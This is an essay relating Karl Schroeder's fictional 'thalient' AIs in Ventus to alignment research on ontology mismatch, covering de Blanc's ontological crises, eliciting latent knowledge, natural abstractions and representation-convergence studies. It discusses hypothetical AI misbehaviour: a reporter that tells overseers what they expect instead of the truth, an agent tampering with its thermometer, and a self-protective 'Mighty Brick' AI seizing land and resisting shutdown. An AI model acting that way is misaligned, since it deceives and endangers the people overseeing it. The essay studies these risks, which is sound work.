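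Schroeder may not mind, because his aims in the essay go beyond physics. He wants people to use scientific results to create new mythologies, and possibly religions, that would all be objectively true and would make nature sacred again. The forum reader in *Thalience and transapient perspective* replies that a religion can be consistent with the evidence without being scientifically valid, since its central claims are usually untestable. This isn't an objection to creating the mythologies, but it is a fair objection to calling them "objectively true", because a poem about the Moon can get all its astronomy right without settling whether we should worship the Moon.

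### Philosophers and gardeners

Twelve years after the novel came out, Schroeder found philosophers who seemed to share his interests. On his website he claims kinship with speculative realism and object-oriented ontology ("ontology" in the philosophical sense, not the programming one), related movements whose members include Graham Harman and Ian Bogost. These thinkers reject what Quentin Meillassoux calls correlationism, the view that we can only talk about things in relation to ourselves. They want to discuss how objects relate to each other when no person is involved, which is close to what Schroeder did with his talking waves. He wanted to "put a stake in the sand" for having got there early, which he admitted was perhaps petty, and he says the philosophers surely reached their ideas without his influence.

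Schroeder says that he substantially agrees with Harman and accepts that things in the world always interact through some kind of mediation, but this doesn't help his argument against Kant. Harman thinks that no object ever fully reaches another. In his best-known example, fire burns cotton without ever touching the cotton's smell or colour. Harman has extended Kant's limit to everything, so a Wind in a stone would be subject to it too.

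Artists have used the word more freely. Maja Kuzmanović and Nik Gaffney of FoAM write that they have used it since the early 2000s to imagine technology as a steward of ecosystems with many species. In their version, thalience could help different species converse, and a thalient machine would choose among several models of the world, taking a scientific approach in some situations and an artistic, spiritual or horticultural one in others. They add that the use of real AI has so far further concentrated capital and control, but they continue to imagine alternatives that include plants and birds.

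## The same gap in AI alignment: human goals and machine concepts

A robot on the Moon can have its own concept of energy without harming anyone. Problems start when people give such a machine a job described in their own terms, because it then has to match words like "settler" or "owner" to a model of the world that may contain neither concept.

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, researchers call this an ontology mismatch. Schroeder's novel is a useful comparison, but they don't seem to have got the idea from him. None of the best-known writing on the subject appears to mention *Ventus*, and the closest link comes from outside the field. In the early 2000s, Sargent wrote in Terse Systems that once AI could redefine its concepts, people probably wouldn't understand them and would need diplomacy to translate.

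### A corridor with an extra square

An AI that starts with human concepts may later replace them, and its new concepts may not match the goals humans gave it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms, so its goal would no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

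The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal as a thermometer reading, which means the same thing in either theory. De Blanc rejects this kind of solution because people care about the room, not the reading, and the agent might tamper with the thermometer. He tries to translate the goal instead.

His example is a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end is worth 1 point, and standing anywhere else is worth nothing. Then the robot discovers that the corridor has five squares.

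De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that turns each new square into probabilities over the old ones. A second map, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse, goes the other way. With a good pair of maps, either model can do the other's work. The robot could take its position in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict a step to the left there and translate the result back, and the answer should match what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the mismatch like this:

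Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

T holds the results of each action x, and A holds what the robot sees from each square. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The printed formula has extra factors in the terms for sight, but this version follows de Blanc's explanation.) He adds the same two terms with the models swapped, and a program searches for the maps that make the total smallest. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

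| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot values a new square by multiplying each number in that square's column by the value of the matching old square and adding the results. New square 5 gets 1 × 1 = 1 and the other new squares get 0, so the robot still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the new middle square would get 0.503 × 2 + 0.496 × 3, or about 2.5.

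The method works poorly for the middle square, because a corridor of four squares has no middle. De Blanc says that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but in his figures the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time and as each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

The settlers on Ventus were in a similar position. De Blanc's map depends only on how things behave, not on their labels. Since the settlers behaved much like other large animals, a map from the Winds' categories to the designers' might have put the settlers about halfway between "owner" and "bear".

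De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also needs both models written out in full, and nobody has done that for the model of the world that a neural network learns.

### The diamond in the vault

If people can't read a network's model, they could try asking the network questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video also looks good if somebody steals the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the lens.

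The network can predict that video correctly only if its internal calculations account for the theft. So the researchers add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people know the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator turns the network's model into human terms. If the network records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two reporters agree in the easy cases, but if people label some of those cases wrongly, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

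The human simulator closely resembles what the Hamburg Manifesto aimed to avoid, a voice that is "ours in disguise". The machine's answers contain only what we would have concluded ourselves. Like Clever Hans, it is reliable as long as the questioner could have known the answer.

Both reporters use human words like "diamond" and "room", but their answers depend on different things. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, only the direct translator's answer changes. A machine can therefore tell us something new using only human words. That should be some comfort to the AI in the novel's Pinocchio passage, which is afraid of repeating human thoughts.

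Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, including penalising complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the more the machine's concepts differ from human ones, the longer the dictionary has to be. If the network represents the world as atoms or fields, a dictionary that translates those into "diamond" could be longer than the model of human reasoning. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so this possibility is enough to rule out the penalty, even though it hasn't been shown to be likely.

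### How alien will the concepts be?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the optimistic view in his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A gear contains vast numbers of moving atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only the gear's angle. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the physical world allows short summaries like this, that human concepts are these summaries, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable AI will probably already have the concept "tree", and its builders will only need to find it.

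Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that some concepts must carry over. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts of some system but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's concept has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once she knows its value, one part of the system tells her nothing more about the others.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out its value from any one part.

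The temperature of a gas that has settled down meets both conditions. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but his variable has to account for everything the parts of the gas have in common, including their temperature. So anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that this is guaranteed only for concepts that meet both conditions, at least approximately.

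"Human" meets this standard fairly well, because almost any cell in a person's body identifies the species, and the Winds do check DNA. "Owner" meets it badly, because no cell contains the information that somebody prepared a planet for this person. Similarly, one commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks "trees" is more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and their long evolutionary history.

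Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects AIs to share some human concepts more than others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are useful for predicting the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on who is doing the understanding. An AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky puts human values among the concepts that depend on the thinker's mind.

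Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself the way a person does. He thinks it might still need the concept to predict people, and that the first jobs he would give a powerful AI, in science and engineering, hardly involve such concepts. This narrows the dispute, but a practical worry remains that an AI can have an excellent concept of what people value and use it to predict them without being guided by it.

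The mismatch in the novel follows Yudkowsky's order. The Winds reliably identify flint and mint but misjudge whom these things are for.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that today's neural networks converge on similar internal representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. If a vision network placed a photo of a lighthouse closest to photos of harbours and cliffs, for example, they checked whether a language network also placed the captions of those photos close together. They found that more capable networks agreed more.

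According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is "already overwhelming". But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of it came from how researchers measured convergence. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues measured how much similarity appeared when they paired items at random, and corrected for it. After this correction, the networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared.

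*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the correction itself could have made the convergence disappear. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared middle or last layers instead of picking the best match, the trend for language models kept its direction. They consider overall convergence an open question.

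Networks can also be alike because they share a design or similar training data. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, while trained ones scored only 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their inputs, and much less alike in how they reasoned about them. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts that belong to the same topic, but only one did so for synonyms in unfamiliar wording. This suggests that models often agree because the same words appear together in their training data.

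Agreement about neighbours is encouraging because a translator needs at least that. But these studies compare networks with each other, and two networks could share a category that no human has.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its internal activity for ideas that human games didn't seem to contain, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles.

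The sample was only four people, and practice may explain part of their improvement. The researchers also discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network, so nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's ideas a grandmaster could never learn. The result still counts against Sargent's prediction that people probably won't understand machine-made concepts. But chess is a favourable case because, unlike the settlers and the Winds, people and AlphaZero start with the same definitions of a bishop and a win.

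### The Mighty Brick

Schroeder doesn't think people need to fear machines with their own concepts. He told FactorDaily that the idea of a rampaging AI reflects a "pretty immature view of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is always about something, and only that something could be an ally or a threat. So it matters a great deal what the AI thinks it is.

Schroeder calls a thalient system that acts in the world an "actant". In some of his stories, actants are AIs that think they are rivers, forests or pods of whales. *Ashes of Candesce*, one of the Virga novels, has an actant called the Mighty Brick, which thinks it is a particular brick on a floor. It is fiercely protective of the brick, but wants only to remain a brick. He says that "if it thinks it's a brick, it'll act like a brick", even if it has godlike intelligence.

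This rules out some dangers, since the Mighty Brick has no use for worshippers and doesn't want to turn the planet into bricks. But unlike a real brick, it is fiercely protective of itself. If someone tried to break it, it would act to stop them, and Schroeder doesn't say how.

A godlike protector would also think about floods, earthquakes and builders. The brick would be safest in a building that nobody could enter, on land that the AI controlled, with no one able to switch the AI off. Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals make the same things useful, including power and survival. The Mighty Brick could seize the whole town even if it wanted only to stay a brick. It might instead settle for ordinary precautions, as a museum does with a vase, but its modest identity wouldn't be enough to protect the town without that restraint.

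Somebody also has to decide what counts as a brick. A brick may still be one if it is chipped, painted, or mortared into a wall, but probably not if someone grinds it up to surface a tennis court. The AI's builders may forget a case if they fix the definition, but an AI that can revise it could have an ontological crisis of its own. De Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful, so a godlike brick can presumably revise its concepts. It might learn that its surface constantly sheds atoms and seal itself in resin, or decide that a brick is really a shape and that steel would hold the shape better. On Ventus, where a thing's identity changes with its form, it might agree to become gravel.

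Such questions could affect many people when the actants are larger. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recalls that American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no height limit, until aeroplanes forced a change. An AI that regarded itself as a farm and kept the old definition would have had a reason to bring down aircraft.

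Schroeder asks how an AI with a forest for a body could be a threat. His first novel, Ventus, has an answer. The Winds live in the trees and the soil, and they destroyed the settlers' machines to protect both.

### A planet and a library

The comparison between Ventus and today's AI fails in one important respect, because the Winds learned from an uninhabited planet, while language models learn from human writing, which is full of owners, guests, tenants and heirs. If a language model had been running Ventus when the ships landed, it would very likely have identified the passengers as settlers, because its training data contains that story many times. In Terse Systems, Sargent expected that defining "punk" to a machine would be a problem in ten or twenty years, but a chatbot can now define the word and argue about which bands qualify.

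Some AI systems are more like the Winds. AlphaZero learned without human examples, and developers now also train language models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where success matters more than sounding like a person. This training could produce categories that don't appear in human writing.

Training on human writing also raises the diamond problem again. Christiano and colleagues warn that it may become increasingly unclear whether a language model is using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. A system that has learned from millions of people is well equipped to be a human simulator. The Winds were very bad at simulating humans, and their mistake was easy to notice because the settlers could see their own machines lying in pieces. A language model could put people in the wrong category and still describe them in the right words, which would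 make the mistake harder to notice.
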